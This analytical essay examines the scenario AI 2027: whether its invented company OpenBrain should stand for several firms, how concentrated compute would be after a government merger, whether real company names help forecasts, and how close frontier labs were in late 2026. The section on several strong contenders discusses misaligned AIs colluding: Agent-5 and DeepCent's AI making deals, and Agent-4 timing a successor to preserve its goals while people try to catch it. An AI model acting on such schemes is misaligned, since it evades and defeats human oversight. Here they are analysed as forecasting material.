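Both governments in *AI 2027* try to create a single leading company. China concentrates chips as well as researchers. By mid-2026 the group led by DeepCent uses almost half of the country's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the group's guarded zone. China has far less computing power than the United States, and its one advantage is that it can put most of what it has behind one project.

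American officials consider doing the same in August 2027. Under one contingency plan, the government would take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of compute from 20 to 50 percent. It would do this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other chief executives resisted, though the government might win them over by offering them a place in the project.

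In the race ending, OpenBrain stays ahead and the government never uses the plan. In the slowdown ending, the President carries out a version of it in November 2027. OpenBrain has shut down Agent-4, which could speed up research 70-fold, and built Safer-1, a more transparent model that barely reaches a 20-fold speedup. DeepCent is catching up, and OpenBrain needs another way to stay competitive.

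The President effectively closes the AGI projects of the top five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The projects' leaders accept nominal payments and join OpenBrain with much of their staff. Under a new management structure, they share control with government officials. OpenBrain ends up with 50 percent of the world's computing power. American users have another 20 percent, but it is spread across small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure.

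Even this does not preserve the lead, and by December the two countries' systems are about equally capable. But OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's computing power, and by February 2028 its multiplier is 200, compared with DeepCent's 150. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them are also slowing Chinese progress by 40 percent. After losing its early advantage, OpenBrain regains the lead with its rivals' chips and the government's help.

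After the merger, OpenBrain literally represents the leading American AI companies, because it employs many of their people and runs on their computers. By then, it matters less whether the original OpenBrain was more like OpenAI or Google. But the merger happens in only one ending, after two years in which OpenBrain has been one company among several, so it cannot explain why OpenBrain was ahead during those years.

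The merger also depends partly on one company already leading. OpenBrain is clearly ahead, so officials know it should receive the data centres. If three companies were level, the government would have to pick one or set up a joint project that none of them owned, and the companies would have more reason to fight the decision.

### How concentrated the merged industry would be

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four companies with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for which the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400, or 2,600. The index is 10,000 for a market with only one company and close to zero for a market with a very large number of small ones.

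The same sum can be calculated from shares of computing power. The scenario does not specify how the trailing American companies divide their 50 percent, so the table treats them as five companies with 10 percent each. It also counts all of China's computing power as DeepCent's, and treats the shares of the users who make up the last 20 percent as too small for their squares to matter.

| | Share before merger | Adds to index | Share after merger | Adds to index |
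|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 400 | 50% | 2,500 |
| Five trailing American companies | 10% each | 500 | 4% each | 80 |
| DeepCent | 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| All others | 20% in total | About 0 | 20% in total | About 0 |
| Total | | About 1,000 | | About 2,680 |

In the slowdown ending, the American computing power that OpenBrain cannot use is divided among many small users, so the final figure would be nearer 2,600. The equal starting shares make little difference, since Dean's uneven shares, with OpenAI at 20 percent and Meta at 6 percent, give about 1,100.

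American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger substantially lessens competition, or tends to create a monopoly, if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above that level. These thresholds come from the 2023 merger guidelines of the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which the second Trump administration decided to keep, according to the Global Legal Post.

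If these were market shares, the merger would raise the index by about 1,680 points and easily exceed both limits. If OpenBrain absorbed one rival with a 10 percent share, the index would reach only 1,400, and absorbing a second of the same size would bring it to 2,000.

The index does not measure who is ahead, though. Before the merger it is about 1,000, well below the official threshold, yet OpenBrain's American rivals are already more than two years of ordinary research behind. If six companies had equal shares of the world's chips, one could still be clearly ahead because it had better algorithms.

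Compute share also differs from market share, which the guidelines cover. Market share usually means a share of sales, whereas companies use computing power to make their products, and an AI developer uses much of it for research. Dean expects the leading company to use 20 percent of its computing power to serve customers in early 2027 and 13 percent by the end of that year, down from 33 percent in 2024.

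At the end of 2027, a leader with 20 percent of the world's computing power would be using only 2.6 percent of the world total to serve customers. A rival half its size that still devoted 33 percent of its computing power to customers would be using 3.3 percent of the world total, and might well sell more. But OpenBrain's products could be so much better that it outsold everyone with very few chips. Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still far ahead of anything OpenBrain's competitors have released.

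## The case against merging different companies into one

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees with most of *AI 2027*, including the strong chance that humanity will effectively be dead within about six years, but disagrees about OpenBrain, the scenario's invented AI company. MIRI published *Thoughts on AI 2027* in April 2025, within days of the scenario, though it gives Harms's own views and not the institute's. Harms goes through the story month by month and, as early as the late 2025 section, objects to "lumping everything" into one company.

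Harms objects that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are notably different from one another, and also "within spitting distance of each other". Harms calls it "very wrong" to imagine a leader whose competitors are three or more months behind, and thinks this would be wrong even if the companies were much alike, because the race between them is a big part of the story.

Either part could be true without the other. If the companies were equally advanced and nearly identical, an author could study one to learn how they would all treat a dangerous model, but would need several companies like OpenBrain to show how they push one another along. If they were very different and one was far ahead, a single company would be enough for the story, but a composite might be the wrong one, because events would depend on the habits of whichever company was actually in front.

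Harms supports the claim about closeness much better than the claim about differences, which comes up mostly in asides. One aside predicts that the leading companies, except perhaps Google DeepMind, will concentrate on coding. Another predicts that in May 2027 Google will have a model about as good as Agent-2 but be so bad at marketing that OpenAI releases its own and takes all the attention. These differences in emphasis and marketing don't show that Google would have handled the warnings about Agent-4 any better than OpenAI.

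Harms makes testable predictions about how close the leading companies will be to one another. Harms expects OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all to have agents comparable to Agent-1 by the end of 2025, though perhaps only internally. In January 2027, competitors would be training agents less than two months behind the leader's. In the scenario, OpenBrain has its "country of geniuses in a data centre" by June. Harms expects that stage closer to August and might call it "countries", because there would be no clear frontrunner.

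A race that close would also undermine one of the scenario's main plot turns, in which China steals Agent-2 because nobody outside OpenBrain has anything like it. Harms expects companies to care less about protecting a model like Agent-1, since anyone could get something similar free from Meta or another company a few months later. Harms also doubts that China would sacrifice valuable spies to steal Agent-2's weights by February 2027, when those spies could keep quietly collecting algorithmic ideas.

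### Keeping up through people and ideas

Harms expects the companies to stay close because of "slipstream effects", named after the reduced wind resistance a cyclist gets by riding just behind another. Researchers take ideas with them when they change companies, and non-disclosure agreements only partly prevent this. Companies also publish some of their results, and others leak through spying and conversations at parties. OpenAI once had a clear lead but had lost it by April 2025, and Harms sees no reason for these effects to stop.

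OpenAI's lost lead is good evidence about a period when people did the research, but weaker evidence about the second half of 2027 as *AI 2027* imagines it. By September OpenBrain is making a year of algorithmic progress every week. A researcher who left then and joined a rival a month later would bring ideas that were about four years behind OpenBrain's, measured at the ordinary pace of research. The researcher might not know the best ideas anyway, because OpenBrain's human staff can barely follow what their AIs are doing. Rivals could still learn from gossip which approaches work, but that would be a shrinking part of what they needed to know.

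Stealing a model's weights avoids this problem, because the thief gets everything the model can do without having to understand it. DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain this way, but an American company that did the same would risk prosecution.

The government also closes some of these channels in *AI 2027*. Starting in May 2027, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models has two months to get a security clearance, and some of the same rules apply at the trailing companies. By August the government is wiretapping OpenBrain's employees. Harms thinks this much secrecy is unlikely without a big change in Silicon Valley's culture, because employees and chief executives love to talk about success. In the MIRI essay, Agent-2 is an open secret, and governments are still mostly oblivious in July 2027.

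So Harms could be right about 2026 but wrong about late 2027. If employees of different companies gossip as freely as they did in 2025 until AI does most of the research, several companies will be almost level when the fastest period of progress begins. After that, ideas may no longer spread quickly enough to keep them level.

Another critic of the scenario, who writes as 1a3orn, has pointed out that AI companies also draw on ideas from outside researchers, whom no company controls. An AI company might have about 500 people doing research, while 10,000 or even 100,000 people elsewhere do work that could advance AI. Automating the company's own researchers would not automate this outside work. If, for illustration, half of a company's algorithmic progress normally came from outside, making the inside half ten times faster would make the whole only 5.5 times faster, and competitors could use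 the outside half too.

1a3orn offers this as a possibility without fully endorsing it. One answer is that most of the people who matter work at about ten organisations, all with nearly the best models and a good share of the world's computing power, so outside research would speed up too. But that supports the forecast of rapid progress more than it supports OpenBrain, because much of the outside research would come from OpenBrain's competitors.

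### Whether a lead would return

A member of the *AI 2027* team, most likely Kokotajlo, conceded a good deal in reply to Harms. The team's wargames keep the American companies separate. Over the previous six months, the writer had come to think that the race was closer than it had seemed, which counted against this part of the scenario. But the writer still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess. Even if the companies were level because OpenAI had faltered, "regression to the mean" would give one of them a lead of a couple of months again within a few years.

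The point about wargames shows that the team knew what it was simplifying. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, and Harms encouraged Kokotajlo to compile statistics from them. Results from games with several American companies would be useful evidence about whether one company usually pulls ahead.

The reply also abandons the scenario's original figure, since a couple of months is less than the three months that *AI 2027* gives as the smallest gap between OpenBrain and the others. Harms objected to leads of three months or more.

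Regression to the mean is the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an unusual one. A student who does far better than usual on one test will probably do a bit worse on the next, because some of the good mark was luck. The idea works for the student because there are plenty of earlier marks to average. Applying it to AI companies requires a figure for the average lead, which the reply doesn't include.

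The choice of average decides almost everything. Let L be today's lead, m the long-run average lead, and r the fraction of any departure from the average that survives each year. The expected lead after t years is then

m + rᵗ(L − m).

Suppose the leader is half a month ahead today, the long-run average lead is three months, and half of any gap between the lead and that average remains after each year. The expected lead after two years is then 3 + 0.25 × (0.5 − 3), or about 2.4 months, which is the couple of months in the reply. If the long-run average is one month instead, the expected lead is about 0.9 months.

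The obvious precedent is OpenAI's lead, but that covers only one company in one period. Lifland has since attributed the lead to OpenAI's early use of far more computing power than its rivals had, and those rivals have been buying chips too. If the cause of the old lead has gone, the average lead from that period is a poor guide to the next period.

A better argument for expecting some lead is that exact ties are rare. Suppose each company's best AI is between zero and six months behind the best that anyone could have built by then, with every delay equally likely and no company's delay affecting another's. The average gap between first and second place is then six months divided by one more than the number of companies. That is two months for two companies, a month and a half for three, and one month for five.

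On these made-up numbers, the reply is about right for a race between two companies but too generous for a race between five. Slipstreaming would reduce the gap further, because a company that can copy the leader is unlikely to fall six months behind.

This argument also doesn't show that the same company would stay in front. OpenBrain's advantage compounds because the company leads from 2025 to late 2027. If Google led in January, Anthropic in May and OpenAI in September, there would always be a leader, but no company would be in OpenBrain's position.

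### Several strong contenders

Gatlen, who responded to the scenario on the forum LessWrong, thinks several American companies are likely to stay competitive even if AI progress becomes very fast. These would probably include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and possibly xAI.

Alexander had defended the single leader by arguing that a small lead in time becomes a large gap in capability once progress speeds up. Gatlen asks why this doesn't apply to DeepCent. If being a few months behind puts Anthropic and Google DeepMind out of contention, it should do the same to a Chinese company with fewer chips, yet DeepCent is a close competitor for most of the story.

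The scenario's answer is the theft of Agent-2, without which it would be hard to explain why DeepCent is closer to OpenBrain than Google is. According to a note in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals together have five times DeepCent's computing power in February 2027. Their staff also live with OpenBrain's staff. Yet in summer 2027 they are about six months behind OpenBrain, judging by their released systems, while DeepCent is only two months behind.

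Gatlen also argues that money can't quickly produce more elite researchers, which keeps companies close together, at least before superintelligence. This is plausible for 2025 and 2026, but in *AI 2027* it stops being true during 2027. In May, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some staff over security, which hurts it only somewhat. In June, removing all its human researchers would still slow research by half, but by then a rival needs chips and a good model more than it needs another hundred researchers.

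Political obstacles to a single leader may last longer. Gatlen thinks Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have enough influence to stop the government from handing the industry to one company or combining their teams and computers. Gatlen points to a passage in the scenario, set in February 2027, where the President's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, argue against nationalising OpenBrain because it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Advisers like these would have even more reason to object if the government were taking their own data centres.

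Having several strong companies would change what the government and each company could bargain for. In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies' lobbying fails because the President already supports OpenBrain. If three companies were equally advanced, the government could turn to another when one refused its conditions. But it couldn't slow everyone down by supervising one company. Each of the others would need a committee like the one that oversees OpenBrain in October, with rules that all the companies accepted. An agreement with China would also do less to make a pause safe for OpenBrain if two American rivals were only weeks behind.

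Bargaining between the AI systems would also change. In the race ending, OpenBrain's Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI agree to build a joint successor whose goals mix their own. Gatlen doubts that they could, because the weaker AI would struggle to check that the stronger one was being honest, and there may be no known way to extract one system's values and build them into another. The work might also take long enough for people to notice.

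Gatlen suggests a simpler deal. Suppose a fight between the two AIs has a 50 percent chance of destroying both, a 40 percent chance of ending in a win for Agent-5 and a 10 percent chance of ending in a win for DeepCent's AI. They could instead hold a lottery that deletes DeepCent's AI with 80 percent probability and Agent-5 with 20 percent. Each would double its chance of winning. But the loser would have every reason to cheat, and there is no stronger third party to enforce the result.

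With several contenders, a third AI or a group of AIs might be able to enforce a deal between two others by punishing whichever side broke it. It could also ruin the deal by attacking the winner or offering one side better terms. Gatlen notes that a weaker AI may still have leverage over a stronger one, for example by getting its government to threaten the other side's data centres. The more contenders there are, the less we can learn about the outcome from a story about only two.

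Rivals could also push a misaligned AI to act sooner. Gatlen expects Agent-4 to delay building Agent-5 until it is confident that Agent-5 will share its goals, but to stop waiting if another company is about to build something better. Gatlen's intuitive estimate is a 58 percent chance that Agent-4 would cause a delay of three months or more if it lacked that confidence. Such a delay could help the people trying to catch Agent-4, but a close race would shorten it. Gatlen is unsure how much having several contenders would change the final outcome.

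### Why China's companies would merge

DeepCent also stands in for several companies, and Harms is "much more okay" with that because Harms expects the Chinese government to be keener than the American one to centralise AI development. Harms is less sure about the date. In comments on mid-2026, Harms doubts that there will be a big push to nationalise, because China seems happy to be a fast follower and stay slightly behind. Harms imagines that by August 2027 China will have been centralising for about six months, which puts the start around February 2027, more than half a year later than in the scenario.

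1a3orn complains that the story never gives China a good reason to nationalise. As 1a3orn remembers the text, the motive is slow progress on algorithms. But the difference between Chinese and American companies in 2025 was much smaller than the difference between a well-run research company and a badly run one, and government officials could hardly see it.

*AI 2027* gives a better reason for combining the companies than this objection suggests. In mid-2026, China's weaker algorithms are the reason for stealing OpenBrain's weights, but the push to combine the companies follows a passage about chips. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, much of it in older hardware that is harder to use, and DeepCent can't overcome the shortage without government support. Officials would easily see this problem, since the government had already been trying to speed up the country's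 chip industry.

Based on the numbers in the notes, the case for pooling is quite strong. In mid-2026 China has computing power equal to 3 million Nvidia H100 chips, and *AI 2027* gives the group led by DeepCent almost half of that, a little under 1.5 million. OpenBrain already had 2.5 million in late 2025 and was building enough to at least double that during 2026. If four Chinese companies had divided the group's chips equally, each would have had fewer than 400,000. Even the combined group is well behind OpenBrain, and separate companies would hardly be competing with it.

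The companies could pool their chips without merging. When 1a3orn raised the problem, a reply that seems to be from Kokotajlo described the plan as "light-touch" nationalisation, in which the companies would mainly benefit from one another's models and algorithmic secrets. That description fits the first months of the story, when the companies only exchange ideas, but it fits less well after all the best researchers are merged into one group.

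1a3orn also asks why China would stop releasing its models openly. Open models reduce American companies' expected profits, and so may reduce investment in those companies. If power depends on combining AI with industry, a country with as much industry as China gains when AI spreads everywhere. Openness also wins China goodwill abroad. The same reply accepted that Chinese companies might keep publishing indefinitely, at least while they were behind. They would then already be sharing much of what the government's new scheme was meant to make them share, with chips the main exception, although OpenBrain could read what they published too.

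The scenario still lacks a reason for the timing of the decision. The General Secretary distrusts software companies, hawks in the Party warn him about the race, and he "finally commits". Harms argues that people seldom change their minds this much without a big event, such as the release of ChatGPT, and the story has no such event. Soon after the scenario's publication, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* described the evidence on whether Beijing had "woken up" to a race for AGI as ambiguous.

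A dangerous model could be that event. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines how Beijing might react to Anthropic's Mythos model after realising how much damage such systems could do in the wrong hands. In one of its invented futures, a senior official implies in August 2026 that developers should share breakthrough models with important ministries and with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent before deploying them. The government gets involved quickly to control the risk, and the companies work together more closely but remain separate.

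## The case for naming real companies

Several invented companies could satisfy critics who want a scenario to keep its companies distinct. There are two main arguments for going further and using real names. One is that a name like OpenBrain conceals nothing, so the author may as well write OpenAI. The other is that readers and forecasters already know a lot about real companies, including who owns and runs them, what they sell and how they have behaved.

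### SE Gyges on OpenBrain

In *AGI: Probably Not 2027* (August 2025), the critic SE Gyges calls OpenBrain a "lightly fictionalized version of OpenAI" and thinks the story resembles a pitch to OpenAI's investors. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion, and expected to lose $8 billion in 2025. It was trying to raise $40 billion, enough to cover such losses for five years. SE Gyges doubts that chatbot subscriptions can close the gap, because competitors sell much the same thing at a similar price. On this argument, OpenAI needs its research to produce something far more profitable, as OpenBrain's does in the scenario. By October 2027 OpenBrain has revenue of $191 billion a year, about fifty times what OpenAI took in during 2024, and is worth $8 trillion.

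OpenBrain's lead also fits this reading. Investors need a reason to prefer OpenAI to its competitors, and a lead of a few months is a good reason and hard for outsiders to check.

S.K., who annotated the essay, replied that the story would work just as well with another company in the lead. SE Gyges answered that it might, but that a story about Google would look very different in places, because Google would be much more likely to use a vastly improved model internally and much less likely to sell it to the public. SE Gyges later explained that Google DeepMind has plenty of cash and doesn't need to sell products it considers dangerous.

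This answer usefully identifies a point where the plot depends on the company. But OpenBrain already does much of what SE Gyges expects of Google, since it keeps Agent-3 to itself and sells only Agent-3-mini. Google might not sell even that, but spies could still steal Agent-2 and the safety team could still find that Agent-4 had the wrong goals.

The government's role might change more. S.K. thinks that selling full-strength models would cause disruption and attract the government's attention sooner. By the same logic, officials might remain unaware for longer if a company sold nothing.

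S.K. also corrected SE Gyges, who had taken one of the scenario's figures to mean that OpenBrain would make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than its competitors. The figure is OpenBrain's research multiplier, which has nothing to do with competitors. SE Gyges accepted the correction but still doubted that AI would speed up research that much so soon. Without the supposed comparison to competitors, the story looks a little less like a pitch.

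### What "OpenBrain is OpenAI" could mean

The statement could mean that readers will think of OpenAI, that the authors modelled OpenBrain on OpenAI, or that the story serves OpenAI's interests. These claims need different evidence, and any could be true without the others.

There is decent evidence, though none from a survey, that many readers will think of OpenAI. S.K. has written an alternative scenario in which rival companies' AIs join a single project called Walpurgisnacht, and even S.K. counts it as an advantage that nobody will mistake this project for OpenAI. SE Gyges expects readers from outside the field, such as Vice President JD Vance, who has said he read the original scenario, to think it is about OpenAI and DeepSeek.

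Still, readers can connect an invented company to other real ones. Some people who replied to SE Gyges thought OpenBrain could be DeepMind. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander credits the scenario with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", an Anthropic model.

*AI 2027* clearly takes a good deal from OpenAI. It lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed it, along with trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since used OpenAI's figures to grade some of their predictions about OpenBrain. SE Gyges adds that Kokotajlo spent years thinking about how OpenAI could come out ahead, and would naturally write from the company's position.

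Another reader, who knew Kokotajlo before he joined OpenAI, objected that he held broadly similar views then, and that most of his co-authors had never worked at such a company. SE Gyges replied that there are many ways to imagine AI improving itself, and that this story follows a technical and commercial path very close to OpenAI's strategy.

That may be right, but OpenBrain may be in the lead simply because OpenAI was probably ahead when the team began writing. A writer with no connection to OpenAI might have put it in front too. Borrowing the company's position and some of its vocabulary is also not the same as predicting that OpenAI, in particular, would hide a dangerous model from the public.

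The claim about OpenAI's interests is the hardest to support. There is some evidence for it: OpenBrain becomes enormously valuable, and in one ending the government closes its American competitors' projects and sells their computers to OpenBrain. SE Gyges points out that any company would love this. But most of the assumptions that would please OpenAI's investors would also please Google's and Anthropic's, since rapid progress would make all three companies more valuable. Only OpenBrain's lead favours OpenAI in particular, and only if readers think OpenBrain is OpenAI.

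OpenBrain also fares badly in the plot. The company loses control of its own AI, and in the race ending nearly everyone dies. SE Gyges sees the warning as dissent from within OpenAI's own creed, like that of a believer who has decided that the church has become too greedy. This reading is possible, because a frightening story can advertise a product's power. But if both praise and condemnation count as promotion, any story about a powerful AI company would seem to count.

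Kokotajlo's history makes deliberate promotion very unlikely. He resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, concerned that it was putting rapid product development ahead of safety, according to *AI Futures Project*, an encyclopedia article about his organisation. He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Another encyclopedia article, *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, puts the equity he risked by refusing at about $2 million, though he kept it in the end. In June 2024 he and other former employees signed a letter warning that leading AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

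SE Gyges accepts that Kokotajlo is sincere but argues that working at OpenAI shaped what he takes for granted. Kokotajlo's departure doesn't rule this out, because someone can resign over one serious disagreement and keep most of the company's other assumptions.

The evidence doesn't include an investor or official who favoured OpenAI because of the story. Vance comes closest. When an interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance was unsure, because China might not pause too. SE Gyges takes this as a sign that the story had failed as an argument for caution, while another commenter was encouraged that Vance would consider a pause at all. If fear of China does make a pause less likely, that benefits every American AI company, not just OpenAI.

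The invented name probably doesn't stop many readers from thinking of OpenAI, so it gives the company only limited protection from blame. It also lets the authors hint at things they might otherwise have to defend. SE Gyges complains that the scenario seems to suggest OpenAI could be heading towards some kind of dictatorship, and that authors who believed this should have made it the focus. S.K. replied that two expandable sections discuss power grabs and who would rule the future. If the scenario had named OpenAI, the authors would have had to give evidence about the company or leave the suggestion out.

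### Real names in *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo had already used real company names in a dated scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). It covers 2022 to 2026, and he wrote each year as a continuation of the one before. The 2022 entry opens with "OpenAI, Google, Facebook, and DeepMind" all having giant models trained on images and video as well as text.

The four names add very little to this prediction. Readers can infer from them that no single company has the technology to itself, but none of the four does anything the others don't. The sentence could be wrong about any of them and the rest of the scenario would hardly change.

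Even this short list dated quickly. Facebook renamed itself Meta within months, and Google later merged its own AI researchers with DeepMind. Anthropic, founded earlier in 2021, isn't on the list.

Naming a politician led to a plainer error. Kokotajlo predicted that political campaigns would use AI to test which messages changed people's opinions, and wrote that they did this a lot "in the lead-up to Harris' election". Donald Trump won in 2024. The prediction about campaigns doesn't depend on who won, so naming a winner only added a chance of error.

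The scenario has a strong record, but we can't learn much about real names from its successes. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had looked at the available technology and asked what people could do with it next. A program that predicts text can become a chatbot, then a chatbot that writes notes to itself before answering, then an agent that uses tools. He didn't need to know which company would take each step. Two of the misses that Alexander lists in *Introducing AI 2027* are errors of timing. American chip controls and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted.

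Kokotajlo's biggest error does involve particular companies. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate territories by 2026, with conservatives building their own email, payments and social network. He told Collier that many technology companies had seemed to be on the left in 2021, and that he had imagined them using AI to moderate discussion ever more effectively. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some of the companies changed sides.

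A forecaster who knew everything about Twitter in 2021 would probably have made the same mistake. Facts about a company's owner and politics help predict its behavior only while they stay true, and the purchase of Twitter changed them.

Treating the companies separately might have helped in another case. Kokotajlo had expected market forces to decide how chatbots talked about their own feelings. Collier pointed out that xAI and Anthropic seemed to have chosen their chatbots' personalities for ideological reasons. The companies also had different customers, since ChatGPT dominated the consumer market while Anthropic competed for businesses and programmers. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

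### Real names in *A History of the Future*

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) depends on real companies much more. In early 2026, xAI releases an AI that can do computer-aided engineering design fairly well if a person checks its work. It gets much better once Tesla and SpaceX "(are forced to) actually start using it", though a shortage of data still limits it.

The names help explain what happens here. Musk runs all three companies, so xAI can get engineering data and can get engineers to use a product that isn't very good yet. OpenAI has no rocket company that could provide either. An author who invented the developer would also have to invent its sister companies and their owner, and readers couldn't judge whether the arrangement was realistic.

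As with the example of Company A, more things have to go right for a prediction that names a real company to come true. Each prediction below includes one claim that could be made about any company and another that depends on the name.

| Period | Laine's prediction about any company | What depends on the name |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A huge training run that mainly adds data and computing power gives disappointing results | The model is Google's Gemini 3 |
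| 2025–26 | AI solves one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics almost unaided | Google DeepMind does it |
| Early 2026 | AI does useful engineering design under supervision | xAI does it, with help from Tesla and SpaceX |
| Late 2026 | A new model has long-term memory and is much better at using a computer | OpenAI releases it and calls it o6 |

If another company's AI had solved the mathematics problem, a grader who marked Laine's whole prediction false would give no credit for the more important half, that an AI would solve it. Naming real companies makes a forecast more informative, but only if readers score the event and the company separately.

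Two events in Laine's scenario also depend on differences between companies, so a story with one leading company could not include them. Anthropic protects its model weights unusually well, so attackers go after OpenAI instead. In late 2027, Anthropic's leaders tell President Trump and other officials that their new model, Claude Epic, is AGI. The officials don't see why this is such a big deal, partly because OpenAI and Google have given them different accounts of what AGI means.

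Three invented companies with different characters could produce the same events, but real names let readers check whether those characters are accurate. Anyone can look up how Anthropic protects its models or what Google tells officials.

Even so, informed people can disagree about how a company would behave. SE Gyges expects Google to keep a vastly better model for internal use. In Laine's story, Anthropic keeps its largest models secret and uses them to train smaller ones and speed up its own research, while Google floods its products with new features. Both predictions are reasonable given what each company was like in 2025, so readers can't tell from the real names which company would hold back a dangerous model.

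### Outdated rankings and invented motives

Some errors in a story that names real companies are harmless because a reader can easily correct them. Laine predicted a model called o6, but Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* identifies OpenAI's newest model as Astra.

An error about which company is ahead does more damage. In Laine's scenario, Claude Epic is the most intelligent model going into 2028, while Google's Gemini is better at predicting text and OpenAI's o6 is better connected to video, images and other products. This split is more realistic than a single ranking, but the plot depends on it. If Google had the most intelligent model, the meeting with Trump might never happen, because Laine's Google dismisses worries about self-improving AI as science fiction. Swapping the names wouldn't fix the story, because each company's behaviour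 comes from its character. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is the leader whichever real company is ahead.

Real names also become less useful the further a scenario goes into the future. Laine mentioned in a comment that the scenario doesn't refer to companies at all in the mid and late 2030s. By then, knowing about today's owners and products would be little help.

The other common worry is that a story about a real company can read as an accusation. In Laine's 2027, OpenAI plays down self-improving AI because Sam Altman wants it, if it is real, to go as far as possible inside the company before the government gets involved. OpenAI's aims may also include "a bit of world domination on the side". Some of this is plainly a joke, but it gives a living person a motive for something that hasn't happened. Readers can't tell how much comes from Altman's record and how much Laine made up. OpenBrain's chief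 executive has no name, so the same motive would just be part of the character.

An author can avoid much of this by using real names for facts that anyone can check and leaving out private motives. The prediction about xAI depends on Musk running three companies, but it doesn't require guessing at his secret plans.

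## How concentrated frontier AI development is

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals were 3 to 9 months behind it. Ten months after publishing the scenario, the group checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) said the race looked closer than predicted, "more like a 0-2 month lead between the top US AGI companies".

The two ranges cover different groups. The range of 3 to 9 months covered all of OpenBrain's rivals, while the newer estimate covers only the top American companies, so a company like Meta could be nine months behind without affecting the newer estimate. It is fairer to compare that estimate with the lag of the scenario's nearest rival, which was three months behind. On that comparison, the forecast missed by at least a month, in the direction Harms had predicted.

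A commenter on the post doubted that any company was still in the lead, because the companies had focused on different things and were ahead in different areas. The commenter asked which company the team thought was in front, and how the team could grade its prediction without deciding. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that he agreed with most of the commenter's points, but he didn't name a company.

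The missing name is a minor problem. People can see that two companies are close without knowing which is ahead, and a range that starts at zero suggests that the team couldn't tell. The point about different areas is more serious, because measuring a lead in months requires a single scale for comparing the companies.

### The best models in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Google's latest models are in its Gemini 4 series. The leading company varies by test.

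Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 166. The new OpenAI and Anthropic models were roughly tied in November too.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. In the October round, each model had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with about as much background as a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that in November their successors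 averaged 82 percent and 65 percent, respectively. Neither successor met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task.

A 17-point gap is large for two models that are level on the index, but a few tasks could account for it. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, the gap amounts to about 187 points in total, which Fable 5.2 could have gained by doing far better on three or four tasks and equally well on the rest.

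Anthropic's lead looks even larger on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to a description that Human Progress reproduces, people compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) lists 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

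However, the OpenAI model in that comparison is the older one. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 also scored about 21 percent, and in October it was level with the best model on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic could go from 21 to 41 percent so quickly, a competitor at 21 percent may be only a short time behind. The projects are also fairly self-contained, as *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out, so doing well on them is weak evidence that a model could take over a research programme, which is what OpenBrain's lead depends on.

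OpenAI comes first on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4 percent for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was first with 12 percent when the benchmark came out on 1 November, but OpenAI overtook Anthropic less than four weeks later.

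| Test | Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October | 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 169 (Opus 5.5) |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | October | 65% (GPT-6 Astra) | 65% (Fable 5.1) |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | November | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 82% (Fable 5.2) |
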